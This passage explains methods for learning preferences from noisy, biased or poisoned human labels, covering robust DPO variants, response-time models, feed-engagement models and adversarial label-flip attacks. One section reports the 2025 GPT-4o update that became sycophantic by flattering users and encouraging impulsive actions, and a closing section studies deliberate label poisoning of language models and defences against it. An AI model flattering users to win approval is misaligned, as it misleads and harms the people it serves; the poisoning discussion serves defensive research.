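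Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can learn the true rewards as accurately as training on error-free labels, provided that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. This condition fits a few people deliberately giving wrong labels in a large dataset better than it fits ordinary human error, which affects about the same share of labels as the dataset grows.

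Experiments compared R3M with the ordinary loss on three simulated robots, using three kinds of error: near-tie noise, short-sighted judgement and deliberate reversal of the clearest pairs. Each error was tested at three strengths, and R3M did better in 26 of the 27 comparisons, though results often varied widely between runs. The largest improvement was for a hopping robot under the strongest near-tie noise, where the average return was 65 per cent of what the robot achieved with the true reward, compared with 36 per cent under the ordinary loss. When the clearest pairs were reversed at the highest rate, neither method exceeded 26 per cent on any robot.

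### Estimating how reliable each person is

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is correct. They use expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing hidden facts from the current model and refitting the model to those guesses. Here the hidden fact is whether an annotator recorded the right option. If the annotator is right with probability η, the odds that a label with margin m is correct are

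e^m × η / (1 − η)

With η = 0.9 and a margin of −2, the label has about a 55 per cent chance of being correct, even though the model scores the other option higher. At a margin of −4, the chance falls to 14 per cent. For each label, training then gives weight w, the probability that the label is correct, to the recorded option and 1 − w to the other. After each batch, RE-PO moves each annotator's η towards the average w of that person's labels.

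With DPO and a fixed η, the pull on a margin is w − σ(m), the same as under the flip-aware likelihood with ε = 1 − η. RE-PO also learns η, separately for each person if the data record who gave which label, so a person's other answers provide evidence about whether a suspect label is correct. If an annotator's η has fallen to 0.7, a label with a margin of −2 has a 24 per cent chance of being correct, compared with 55 per cent if η is 0.9.

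Cao and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers and the score corrects for their length. RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8 to 31.8 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Because the baseline was ordinary DPO, these results don't show how much of the gain came from telling the annotators apart.

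The largest reported gain, from 28.5 to 35.5 per cent, came from data with no annotator names, where all labels shared one η. The gain also depended on the starting value of η, with 0.9 giving 35.5 per cent and 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 each giving about 31.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to each person's true reliability if the model already predicts the true preference probabilities. A badly wrong starting model could instead cause RE-PO to give wrong labels more weight than correct ones. RE-PO also assumes that everyone shares one underlying preference, so a careful annotator with unusual taste looks unreliable.

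### Reversing or blending

If a label is almost certainly wrong, reversing it recovers information that discarding would waste. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, divide each label's influence among three possibilities: the label is correct, it is reversed, or the options are tied. They subtract a running average from the pair's margin and divide by a running standard deviation, giving a standardized margin z. The three possibilities then get weights proportional to

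- correct: π_c × e^(z/τ)
- reversed: π_r × e^(−z/τ)
- tied: π_t × e^(−|z|/τ′)

The constants π are starting weights, and τ and τ′ control how sharply the weights respond to z. The training loss blends the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss for the opposite label, and a loss that pushes the margin towards zero. PLC-DPO starts with ordinary DPO, then applies this blended loss most strongly to pairs where one possibility clearly dominates.

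Subtracting the average can make a pair count as evidence for a reversal even when the model agrees with the label. For example, if the average margin and the standard deviation are both 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −0.5. Cho and colleagues describe the weights as training signals, not as verdicts on the labels.

In tests of PLC-DPO, removing the option to reverse labels lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0 to 51.6 per cent, while removing the tied option lowered it only to 57.6. When 5 to 30 per cent of the labels were flipped, PLC-DPO had the highest win rate each time. At 30 per cent it reached 61.9, ahead of ROPO with 56.9, RE-PO with 38.8 and rDPO with 26.9. The test with flipped labels used only 80 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 points.

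Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO averaged 60.5 per cent, RE-PO 49.2 and ROPO 46.7, where 50 means no improvement on DPO. The papers that introduced RE-PO and ROPO report clear gains, so the ranking evidently depends on who runs the comparison.

### One RW-DPO update, step by step

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each choice a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. It models the probability of the recorded choice as wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m). This is the flip-aware likelihood with a separate flip rate, 1 − w, for each choice. At w = 1, the choice trains the model as it would in DPO. At w = ½ it has no effect, and at w = 0 it counts as a choice of the other option.

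One label per pair isn't enough to determine a free weight for every pair, so RW-DPO adds a penalty for lowering a pair's weight w below 1. Suppose the viewer's click on a 150-minute film has a margin of −3. With the settings from the language-model experiment, the update works as follows.

1. RW-DPO divides the margin by a measure of how much recent margins vary, based on medians so that a few extreme pairs barely affect it. If this is 1.5, the standardized margin is −2. RW-DPO doesn't subtract the average, so a negative value still means that the model disagrees with the label.
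2. It converts the result to an agreement score g = tanh(−2/2) = −0.76. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.
3. Choices with a standardized margin of −0.85 or more keep a weight of exactly 1. This click falls below that cut, so it gets a new weight w = k(1 − g) / (2|g|(1 + k)), where k is the current price of lowering the weight. At the start k is 1.34, which gives w = 0.66.
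4. A lower weight reduces the price to k = 1.34 + ln(w)/3.96. Repeating the calculation with the new price gives 0.64, where the weight settles.
5. The model takes a training step. Under DPO this click would pull on the model with a strength of 0.95. With a weight of 0.64 its pull is 0.03.

A weight of 0.64 removes nearly all of the click's influence, though it may look like a mild discount. When the model strongly favours the other film, a flip is a more likely explanation for the recorded click than a genuine choice, even if the chance of a flip is modest.

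With these settings, no weight can fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO never reverses a label. Another setting lets the penalty reach zero, after which the weight drops to 0. With this setting and a cut of 1, RW-DPO reverses labels with a standardized margin below −1.87.

RW-DPO needs a reasonable starting point because reversing every label and replacing every w with 1 − w leaves the likelihood unchanged. A model that treats almost everyone's labels as wrong therefore fits the data as well as one that treats almost everyone's labels as right. The penalty favours the second, and training starts with ordinary DPO to bring the model closer to it.

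Luo and colleagues prove that, when a fixed share of choices is flipped, their method learns the right direction of preference and finds the flipped choices on clear pairs. The proof assumes that scores are weighted sums of features, that the gaps between scores grow as data accumulate, and that the starting model's direction is already roughly right. It doesn't cover the settings used for the language model.

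In simulations with known scores, RW-DPO detected flipped choices more reliably when the preferences were clear. When flips occurred only on pairs whose scores differed by at least 3.5, it flagged 95 per cent of the flips, and 91 per cent of its flags were correct. When flips could also occur on pairs with differences as small as 1.5, it flagged 70 per cent of them, and 83 per cent of its flags were correct.

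### The 2026 language-model benchmark

To test the method on text, Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They flipped 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the labels at random and repeated each run with three random seeds. After two passes through the data, each model answered 2,000 prompts. A reward model compared the answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50 per cent means the two models did equally well. They gave rDPO and label smoothing the true flip rate.

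| Win rate against DPO on unflipped labels | 0% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

DPO's score fell by more than 11 points as the share of flipped choices rose from 10 to 30 per cent. rDPO recovered 3.5 to 5.5 points of DPO's losses, while label smoothing did worse than DPO at every flip rate. The two methods that assess each choice separately stayed near 54 at every rate. RW-DPO's score rose slightly with more flips, but this is probably noise, because its three runs at 30 per cent had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

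The model is small, and the artificial flips affect easy and hard pairs alike, which human errors probably don't. A reward model scored the answers, and it may give high scores to a style that people would not. Luo and colleagues also tested their own method and chose its cut using one of the twelve combinations of flip rate and seed in the results. PLC-DPO did equally well with its published settings, which makes the stable win rates more credible.

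### Where the gains come from

The win rates don't show whether either method found the mistakes. Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could check RW-DPO's flags directly. The last column gives the flip rate that would remain after dropping every flagged pair.

| Labels flipped | Share of pairs flagged | Share of flips found | Share of flags that are flips | Flip rate without flagged pairs |
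|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8% | 31% | 24% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 31% | 40% | 16% |
| 30% | 17.9% | 30% | 50% | 26% |

When 20 per cent of the labels were flipped, RW-DPO flagged about 15 of every 100 pairs. About six of these had flipped labels and nine had correct ones, and it missed the other 14 flips. Its flags were therefore right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for flagging at random. But reversing all the flagged labels would have raised the number of wrong labels from 20 to 23 in every 100.

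Removing the flagged pairs would lower the flip rate only from 20 to 16 per cent. DPO's results suggest that this would add about 1.5 points, yet RW-DPO beat DPO by 12. Most of RW-DPO's advantage must therefore come from something other than finding the flips.

PLC-DPO provides more direct evidence. When Luo and colleagues recalculated how much weight it placed on reversed labels, the weight was spread evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs, as if the method could not tell them apart. Its win rates were still as good as RW-DPO's. The comparison of weights is somewhat unfair to PLC-DPO, because they recalculated its weights from the fully trained model, which may already have memorized some of the flips, but took RW-DPO's from the training run. Cho and colleagues report better results from their own check with 20 per cent corruption, where a flipped pair received a higher reversal weight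 than an unflipped one 73 per cent of the time.

Both methods also helped when nobody had flipped any labels. After one pass through the original data, DPO's win rate was 37.8 per cent, while RW-DPO and PLC-DPO were both above 48. Errors in the original labels are unlikely to explain a 10-point gap. On held-out comparisons, the two methods ordered the answers less accurately than DPO. With 30 per cent of the labels flipped and two passes through the data, RW-DPO was right on 61 per cent of pairs and DPO on 65.

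A likely explanation is that both methods reduce the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts, whether or not those labels are correct. This changes how far and in which direction training moves the model, and the judge preferred the result. That may be enough for a developer who wants better answers, but someone who wants a list of mislabelled choices should check these flags before relying on them.

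### Asking again

Asking the same question again provides information that the first label and the model's scores can't. If errors are independent and ε = 0.2, a majority of three answers is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time and a majority of five is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time. A third answer is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens 32 per cent of the time, so a majority of three takes 2.3 answers on average. A majority of five takes 3.6 on average if the questioning stops as soon as three answers agree.

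However, a learner gains more per question from new pairs than from repeated ones. The number of comparisons needed to learn a shared rule is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)², so a single label with ε = 0.2 is worth 0.36 of an error-free one. The majority answer from asking three times is worth 0.63, or 0.27 per question if the third question is asked only when the first two answers disagree. Repeats make sense when new pairs are scarce or expensive, when the model would memorize single labels, or when a particular answer matters for its own sake.

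Repeated questions also become more efficient when a method such as RW-DPO chooses which pairs to repeat. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 comparisons have flipped labels, and RW-DPO flags about 1,530 of the 10,000 pairs. The developer asks for a new answer to each flagged pair, asks once more if that answer contradicts the label, and reverses the label if the second answer contradicts it too. If 20 per cent of the new answers are wrong, this takes about 2,200 questions and removes a net 360 wrong labels. The same procedure on 1,530 random pairs would remove about 150. Flags that are too unreliable for automatic correction can therefore still help the developer decide which pairs to ask about again.

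Asking a person to make the same choice again helps little when the options are nearly tied, and it can't correct an error that recurs each time, such as clicking on a striking poster. If the person varies their answers on purpose, the majority answer doesn't show which choices were mistakes.

### How long the choice took

Response time is easier to collect than a second answer, because a website can record it without asking the viewer anything. The standard model of how response time relates to preference is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. It describes a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. Evidence for film A pushes the total up, evidence for film B pushes it down, and the viewer clicks when the total reaches an upper or lower barrier. The larger the difference in value between the films, the faster the total drifts towards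 the barrier for the film the viewer values more.

If the drift is v, the barriers are at a and −a, and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(A chosen) = σ(2av) and average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of d = 2av, and the average decision time shrinks as the gap grows. Decision time is therefore most useful where choices carry the least information about the strength of a preference. At a gap of 5 the viewer picks the better film 99.3 per cent of the time, so a few dozen choices barely distinguish it from a gap of 4, but the decision times still differ. The last column of the table shows how many untimed choices provide as much information about the gap as one timed choice, assuming the barriers are known and the recorded time includes only the decision.

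| Gap d | Worse film chosen | Average time (gap of 0 = 1) | Untimed choices equal to one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.39 | 15 |

Learning methods now use this. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals v/a, which is proportional to the difference in value. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) fits preferences to this ratio, and its method learned faster than methods that used only choices in simulations based on three datasets of real choices. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds a training loss for reward models on the same idea. It proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the error can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards when learning from choices alone, but only polynomially when response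 times are added.

These methods improve the estimated scores, which helps a learner recognize contradictions. But in the basic drift-diffusion model, right and wrong choices on the same pair have the same distribution of response times. A slow answer is evidence of a mistake only because it suggests that the pair was close. If the learner already knows the gap, the response time doesn't help it tell whether a particular choice was a mistake, so the limit of 1/(1 + e^|d|) still applies.

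In *Time Will Tell* (2021), the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer obtained a result that requires no particular model of noise. Without assumptions about the noise, choice frequencies don't reveal which option a person values more on average. Suppose film A seems better by 1 point on 60 per cent of evenings, and film B seems better by 3 points on the other 40 per cent. The viewer usually picks A but values B more by 0.6 points on average.

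Response times can settle such cases if people decide faster when the difference feels larger. Suppose that, for any time limit after the question appears, the viewer picks A within it on at least as many evenings as B. Then A has an advantage of any given size or more at least as often as B does, so the average must favour A. In the film example the viewer picks B quickly and A slowly, so B leads at first and A leads only later. The test is therefore inconclusive, which is better than wrongly naming A. But it needs many timed choices on the same pair, and datasets for language models usually contain only one.

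### Fast because certain, or fast because careless

In all of these results, a fast choice counts as a sign of a strong preference, but an impulsive click is fast too. In laboratory studies, errors tend to be faster than correct answers when experimenters tell people to hurry, and slower when they ask for accuracy. Later versions of the drift-diffusion model reproduce the fast errors by letting the starting point vary, so that the total sometimes begins close to the wrong barrier.

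A learner can partly separate the two by combining the decision time with the model's scores. Suppose the film viewer thinks before making 90 per cent of choices and clicks on impulse in the other 10 per cent. When thinking, the viewer picks the long film 5 per cent of the time and clicks within a second 30 per cent of the time. On impulse, the viewer picks the long film half the time and clicks within a second 90 per cent of the time. These figures give the following probabilities that a click was impulsive.

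| Film clicked | Within a second | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 77% | 14% |
| Short | 15% | 1% |

A fast click is strong evidence of an impulse only when it also contradicts the scores. Discarding all fast clicks would mostly remove quick, correct choices of the short film, but trusting them all would give extra weight to the stray ones.

This depends on the scores being right. Suppose the long film is a western and the viewer loves westerns, picking them 95 per cent of the time after thinking and deciding within a second on 60 per cent of those occasions. A fast click on the film is then impulsive only 8 per cent of the time. A site with no data on the viewer's taste for westerns would still put that probability at 77 per cent, and would therefore discount clicks that are evidence of the taste.

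Response times are harder to interpret for chatbot answers. Annotators spend most of the time reading, so the total depends on the length of the answers and on interruptions. A very short time may mean that the annotator didn't read the answers. A film site can also look for later evidence, such as whether the viewer kept watching.

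## What if the deviations follow a pattern?

More data averages out random slips but reinforces an error that follows a pattern. The film viewer swayed by posters picks the longer film 2 per cent of the time when its poster is plain and 30 per cent when it is striking. One long film in five has a striking poster. Suppose all the short films have plain posters and the site adds a weight for striking posters to its Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds of choosing the long film are −3.89 with a plain poster and −0.85 with a striking one, so as data accumulates the weight approaches the difference, about 3.0. If the same overall share of stray clicks, 7.6 per cent, occurred at random regardless of the poster, the weight would approach zero.

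| Recorded choices | Poster weight if the slips are random | Poster weight if posters attract the clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 ± 0.6 | 3.0 ± 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 0 ± 0.06 | 3.0 ± 0.06 |

Each range contains the estimate in about 95 per cent of samples. A hundred times as much data makes both ranges ten times narrower, so the fit more strongly supports the conclusion that posters don't matter in one case and that they do in the other. With a weight of 3.0, the model predicts that the viewer will choose a 100-minute film with a striking poster over an equally good one with a plain poster 95 per cent of the time.

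Early stopping doesn't prevent this, because models learn shared patterns before they memorize single records. Of the 76 stray clicks in 1,000 choices, 60 share a pattern: they involve a striking poster and affect the same weight.

### Predicting the next click and inferring what the person wants

Testing the model on new clicks would not expose the problem. Without the poster weight, the site can do no better than predict a 7.6 per cent chance of a long film every time, which gives an average logistic loss of 0.27. With the weight, the loss on new clicks falls to 0.20. A developer who chooses the model that best predicts held-out clicks will keep the poster weight, because those clicks follow the same pattern as the ones used for training.

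That is the right decision for predicting clicks but the wrong one for finding out which films the viewer wants to watch. Both tasks use the same records, but the impulse is signal for the first and error for the second. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, writing with the economist Jens Ludwig, later called this difficulty the inversion problem. Predicting behaviour only requires finding what tends to follow what, whereas inferring a preference requires working backwards from the behaviour to the state of mind that produced it.

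*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the mistake with a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

### When longer sessions mean less value

Kleinberg and colleagues turned this into a model of someone scrolling through a feed. The user has an impulsive system, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective system, which thinks ahead. Four quantities determine what happens:

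- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive system.

Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive system, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective system decides. It stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, items have no value to it, but the user can't leave until one fails to appeal to the impulsive system. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time. The totals are

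expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective system also decides whether to open the app, and leaves it closed if the expected net value is negative. With W = 1 and v̄ = 1.5, the formulas give the following results.

| Content | p | q | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 items | 5 |
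| Harder to stop | 0.5 | 0.90 | 11 items | 4 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 items | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.85 | 0.90 | User stays away | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 items | 7 |

Two changes to the feed each lengthen the session from 10 items to 14. One raises the session's value to the user from 5 to 7, while the other lowers it from 5 to 1, and a platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. If the platform keeps making the feed harder to stop, sessions lengthen steadily to 15 items, where the net value reaches zero. Any further step makes the user quit altogether, which a platform that took long sessions as a sign of satisfaction would not expect.

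Appealing to impulses isn't always bad for the user. Suppose content that is harder to stop is also more enjoyable, so that v̄ = 1.5 + 0.4p. The net value is then highest at p = 0.5, where it is 6 and the session lasts 11 items. The session is longest at p = 0.9, at almost 19 items, but its net value there is zero. A platform that raises p to lengthen sessions therefore serves the user up to p = 0.5 and does harm beyond that.

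The platform in this model sells no advertising and aims only to please its users, so the harm comes entirely from misreading their behaviour. The model is theoretical, though, and doesn't estimate how much scrolling is impulsive. It also assumes that users know how much a typical visit is worth to them, and counts the reflective system's preferences as the real ones. Someone who thinks an enjoyable impulse has value in itself would calculate the totals differently.

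### Thumbs-up feedback and a sycophantic chatbot

Judgements that users give by pressing a button can lean in a consistent direction, just as clicks can, although they seem safer to rely on. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an account in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

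According to that account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

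The account lists the thumbs-up data as one cause among others, without measuring how much they contributed. It includes no claim that users pressed the wrong button, and many of them may have liked the flattering answer when they read it, just as the film viewer likes the poster. Such a rating is a deviation if the same person would no longer approve of the answer after acting on its advice.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Immediate approval from users was a poor check for it, since the new reward signal also came from immediate approval.

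### Known biases can be informative

A learner that knows how a person errs can use the errors as evidence. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of imperfect decision-making, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism, loss aversion and plain random choice. Each person moved through a world with ten states and two possible actions in each. A Bayesian learner watched up to 30 actions and tried to identify which of 64 sets of rewards the person was pursuing.

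If the learner knew the bias exactly, seven of the eight kinds of bias could make the rewards easier to identify than perfectly rational behaviour did, but only at some strengths. Extreme strengths often made the task harder. The comparison used the most helpful strength of each bias, so it doesn't show that a typical bias helps.

Chan and colleagues found much the same in a gridworld based on the game Frozen Lake, where a simulated person crosses a map of squares one step at a time. Biased people behaved differently under some sets of rewards for which a rational person behaved the same way.

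A simpler grid shows why. A walker can collect only one of two prizes, and prize B is worth five times as much as prize A. A patient walker takes B wherever it is, so its choices reveal only that B is worth more. A short-sighted walker halves a prize's value for every step needed to reach it. If B is two steps further away than A, B seems worth 1.25 times as much as A, so the walker takes B. If B is three steps further away, it seems worth 0.63 times as much, so the walker takes A. A learner that accounts for the halving can infer from these two choices that B is worth between four and eight times as much as A.

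Now suppose B is always at least three steps further away than A, and the learner assumes that the walker is patient but makes random errors. The walker takes A every time. Each choice makes the learner more confident that A is worth more, even though B is worth five times as much. A learner that ignored the choices would at least have remained undecided. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that treating a systematically biased person as noisy but rational sometimes led to worse conclusions than keeping the prior.

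Their driving example shows both effects. A rational driver merges in the same way whether or not the driver likes high speeds, so an observer can't infer that preference from the manoeuvre. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right, while one who prefers to go slowly merges and stays in lane.

Random choice was one of the helpful imperfections, just as occasional errors help a Bradley-Terry model measure how close two options are. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumed the right kind of bias, but only approximately the right strength, still did better than one that assumed random noise. The practical difficulty is that real people combine several biases, and the learner isn't told which ones.

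### Patterned flips turn the fitted preference

Luo and colleagues compared random and patterned flips in their simulations of RW-DPO, the method that gives every choice its own reliability weight. The true preference was a weighted sum of 10 or 50 features. They measured the angle between the learned feature weights and the true ones. The angle is zero when the learner has the relative importance of every feature right.

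DPO's average angle error was 0.383 radians (22 degrees) with random flips at rates from 10 to 40 per cent. The error rose to 0.591 radians (34 degrees) when the flips were concentrated on comparisons that scored high on an irrelevant feature. The methods designed for noisy labels barely reduced the error, with results between 0.566 and 0.592 radians.

The two averages come from data with different feature distributions, normal in the random test and lopsided in the patterned test. When the features were normally distributed, patterned flips increased the error in the direction no more than random ones did, so a pattern in the flips is not always enough to cause this damage. A learner with error-free labels was off by about 9 degrees in both tests, so the lopsided features did not increase the error by themselves.

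| Patterned flips | DPO | rDPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 16° | 14° |
| 20% | 24° | 24° | 22° |
| 30% | 37° | 37° | 36° |
| 40% | 58° | 58° | 59° |

Luo and colleagues tuned every method on comparisons with labels known to be clean, which most developers don't have. Even with this advantage, rDPO, which corrects for a uniform flip rate, produced exactly the same direction as DPO. RW-DPO improved the direction by two or three degrees at the lower flip rates but did not improve it at 40 per cent.

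If the features are spread evenly in all directions, random flips shrink all the learned weights by the same factor without changing their direction, so scaling the weights back up can correct the error. Patterned flips can change the direction. Suppose a person always picks the better option before any choices are flipped, and a wrong set of weights points 36 degrees away from the true set. With evenly spread features, the two sets give different answers for a fifth of comparisons. If exactly those choices are flipped, the wrong weights fit every recorded choice, while the true weights contradict 20 per cent of them.

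A method that looks for labels the model contradicts would find none, because ordinary training has already given the model the wrong weights. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that RW-DPO would stay near the wrong weights if it started there.

### Learning where the flips occur

If errors depend on features that the learner can observe, it can estimate that dependence along with the preference. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, proposed flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO, which gives each comparison x a flip probability

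ε(x) = σ(ω · h(x) + ω₀)

Here h(x) lists features of the comparison, which are the lengths of the answers, their probabilities under the language model, and the scores that model gives them. The learner fits the weights ω and the constant ω₀. The training loss is the flip-aware likelihood with ε(x) in place of the single flip rate.

Training alternates between the flip model and the language model. If a comparison's estimated flip rate exceeds one half, that comparison trains the language model towards the answer that the label rejected.

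The language model and the flip model jointly explain the same labels, so training needs some way to separate their contributions. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model recovers the clean preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the flip model converges to the correct weights if the preferences are correct. Neither result covers the usual case, in which both start out wrong. The second result also requires features that vary independently enough to tell their effects apart. If long answers were always improbable ones, for example, no amount of data could show whether length or improbability caused the errors.

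In the film example, the viewer clicks on a long film rather than a short one 30 per cent of the time when the long film has a striking poster. A poster weight of 3.0 in the preference explains this, and so does a flip rate of 29 per cent on those pairs with no poster weight. The learner can't tell these explanations apart from choices between short and long films, but it can from choices between two equally good short films, only one of which has a striking poster. The poster weight predicts that the viewer will pick the film with the striking poster 95 per cent of the time, while the flip rate predicts 50 per cent, because randomly reversing a 50-50 choice leaves it 50-50.

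This also shows a limit of FA-DPO, whose features stay the same if the two answers are swapped. Its flip model can therefore learn where people make more errors, but not which answer the errors favour. It can capture an annotator who gets careless when both answers are long, but not one who always leans towards the longer answer, because that person's error rate is high when the longer answer is worse and low when it is better. The preference part of the model would instead learn this bias as a preference for length.

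FA-DPO did very well on simulated flips that fit its assumptions. Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback and measured how often it ordered unflipped test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO | ROPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 58.9% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

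The accuracy of FA-DPO hardly changes between 20 and 40 per cent flips, while the other methods fall to near chance. But the simulation made the flips unusually easy to recognize. It calculated a flip probability from the features of each pair and reversed every label for which this exceeded 0.8, so the features completely determined which labels were flipped. Human errors are unlikely to follow such an exact rule. Xu and colleagues did make the one they simulated harder to learn by giving the flip model only the lengths. The generated answers also improved less than the accuracy suggests. At 40 per cent flips, FA-DPO had a win rate of 69.8 per cent, compared with 67.3 for ROPO and 64.4 for DPO.

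The starting point mattered here too. On a second dataset with 20 per cent of labels flipped, accuracy was 97 to 99 per cent when the researchers trained the flip model first, using what the language model had learned early in training, and 77 to 85 per cent when they skipped that step.

### Can choices alone separate preferences from errors?

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the difficulty is not specific to any one method. They describe a person's behaviour, which is all the learner sees, as the result of two unknowns, a reward and a planner. The reward represents what the person wants, and the planner turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases.

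Many pairs of reward and planner produce the same actions. The film viewer may prefer films of up to 120 minutes and get distracted by posters. Or the viewer may be perfectly rational and want what the records show, including a long film whenever its poster is striking. Or the viewer may hate every film they clicked and reliably choose the worse option. A planner that ignores rewards and always clicks in this pattern would also fit, whatever the viewer wants. More choices can't rule out any of these explanations, because they all predict the same choices.

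Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out a viewer who always acts against their own wishes. Once a program can reproduce the person's behaviour, it takes only a few more lines to add that everything they did was exactly what they wanted, or the opposite of what they wanted. Those explanations are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be. The sensible explanation has to specify the person's real wants and real biases separately, and is probably longer.

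The argument shows that preferences can't be learned from behaviour without assumptions about how people err. Modest assumptions may be enough, though, and every method in this field makes some. RW-DPO, for example, assumes that fewer than half of all choices are wrong, which excludes the viewer who always chooses the worse film.

To account for the poster, the site needs a further assumption, which it can combine with an experiment. It could randomly show some visitors a plain poster and others a striking one for the same 150-minute film. Since the film is identical, any difference in clicks comes from the poster. If the site also assumes that nobody chooses a film in order to own its poster, it can keep the poster weight when predicting clicks and set it to zero when recommending films.

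Evidence can also come from outside the choice. If a viewer abandons most of the long films after ten minutes, rates them poorly or turns on a filter that hides them, there is reason to think the clicks were mistakes. Interpreting each of these signals also requires an assumption, because people can abandon a film on impulse too. But that assumption is weaker than assuming that every click reflects a preference, and several signals can support one another. In the engagement model, the decision to return to the app is one such signal, because the reflective system makes it.

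Another approach is to learn people's biases from their behavior in situations where their goal is known, then account for those biases when inferring their goal in other situations. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with simulated people in gridworlds. The approach works only to the extent that biases carry over from one situation to another.

### People who want different things

A pattern can also come from combining the choices of several people, even if none of them makes a mistake. Suppose four in five viewers prefer film A by a score gap of 1, and the rest prefer film B by a gap of 5. The average gap favours B by 0.2. If each viewer chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins 59 per cent of the pooled choices. A would win just as often if every viewer preferred it by 0.35, so the average can't be worked out from choices on this pair.

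Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain that a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data converges to a ranking like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others. Collecting more choices doesn't move this ranking towards the average. They prove that adding response times can recover the average, even from anonymous people who each answer once, provided they all need the same amount of evidence to decide.

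A majority vote would also choose A, so whether the model should aim for the average is a separate question. But the strong minority preference for B isn't an error, and a method that discounts choices that disagree with the model would move the ranking further from the average.

### Flips that someone chose to do harm

Deviations do the most damage when someone designs the pattern. An attacker who can reverse K labels will pick the ones that change the model most, while random flips also fall on pairs where a reversal does little harm. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies such attacks on language models whose scores are weighted sums of features.

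In such a model, reversing a label changes its pull on the weights by β times the difference between the two answers' features. This amount stays the same throughout training, so a developer can calculate beforehand how much harm each reversal could do. Yang and colleagues' method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons whose reversal could do the most harm, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less influence.

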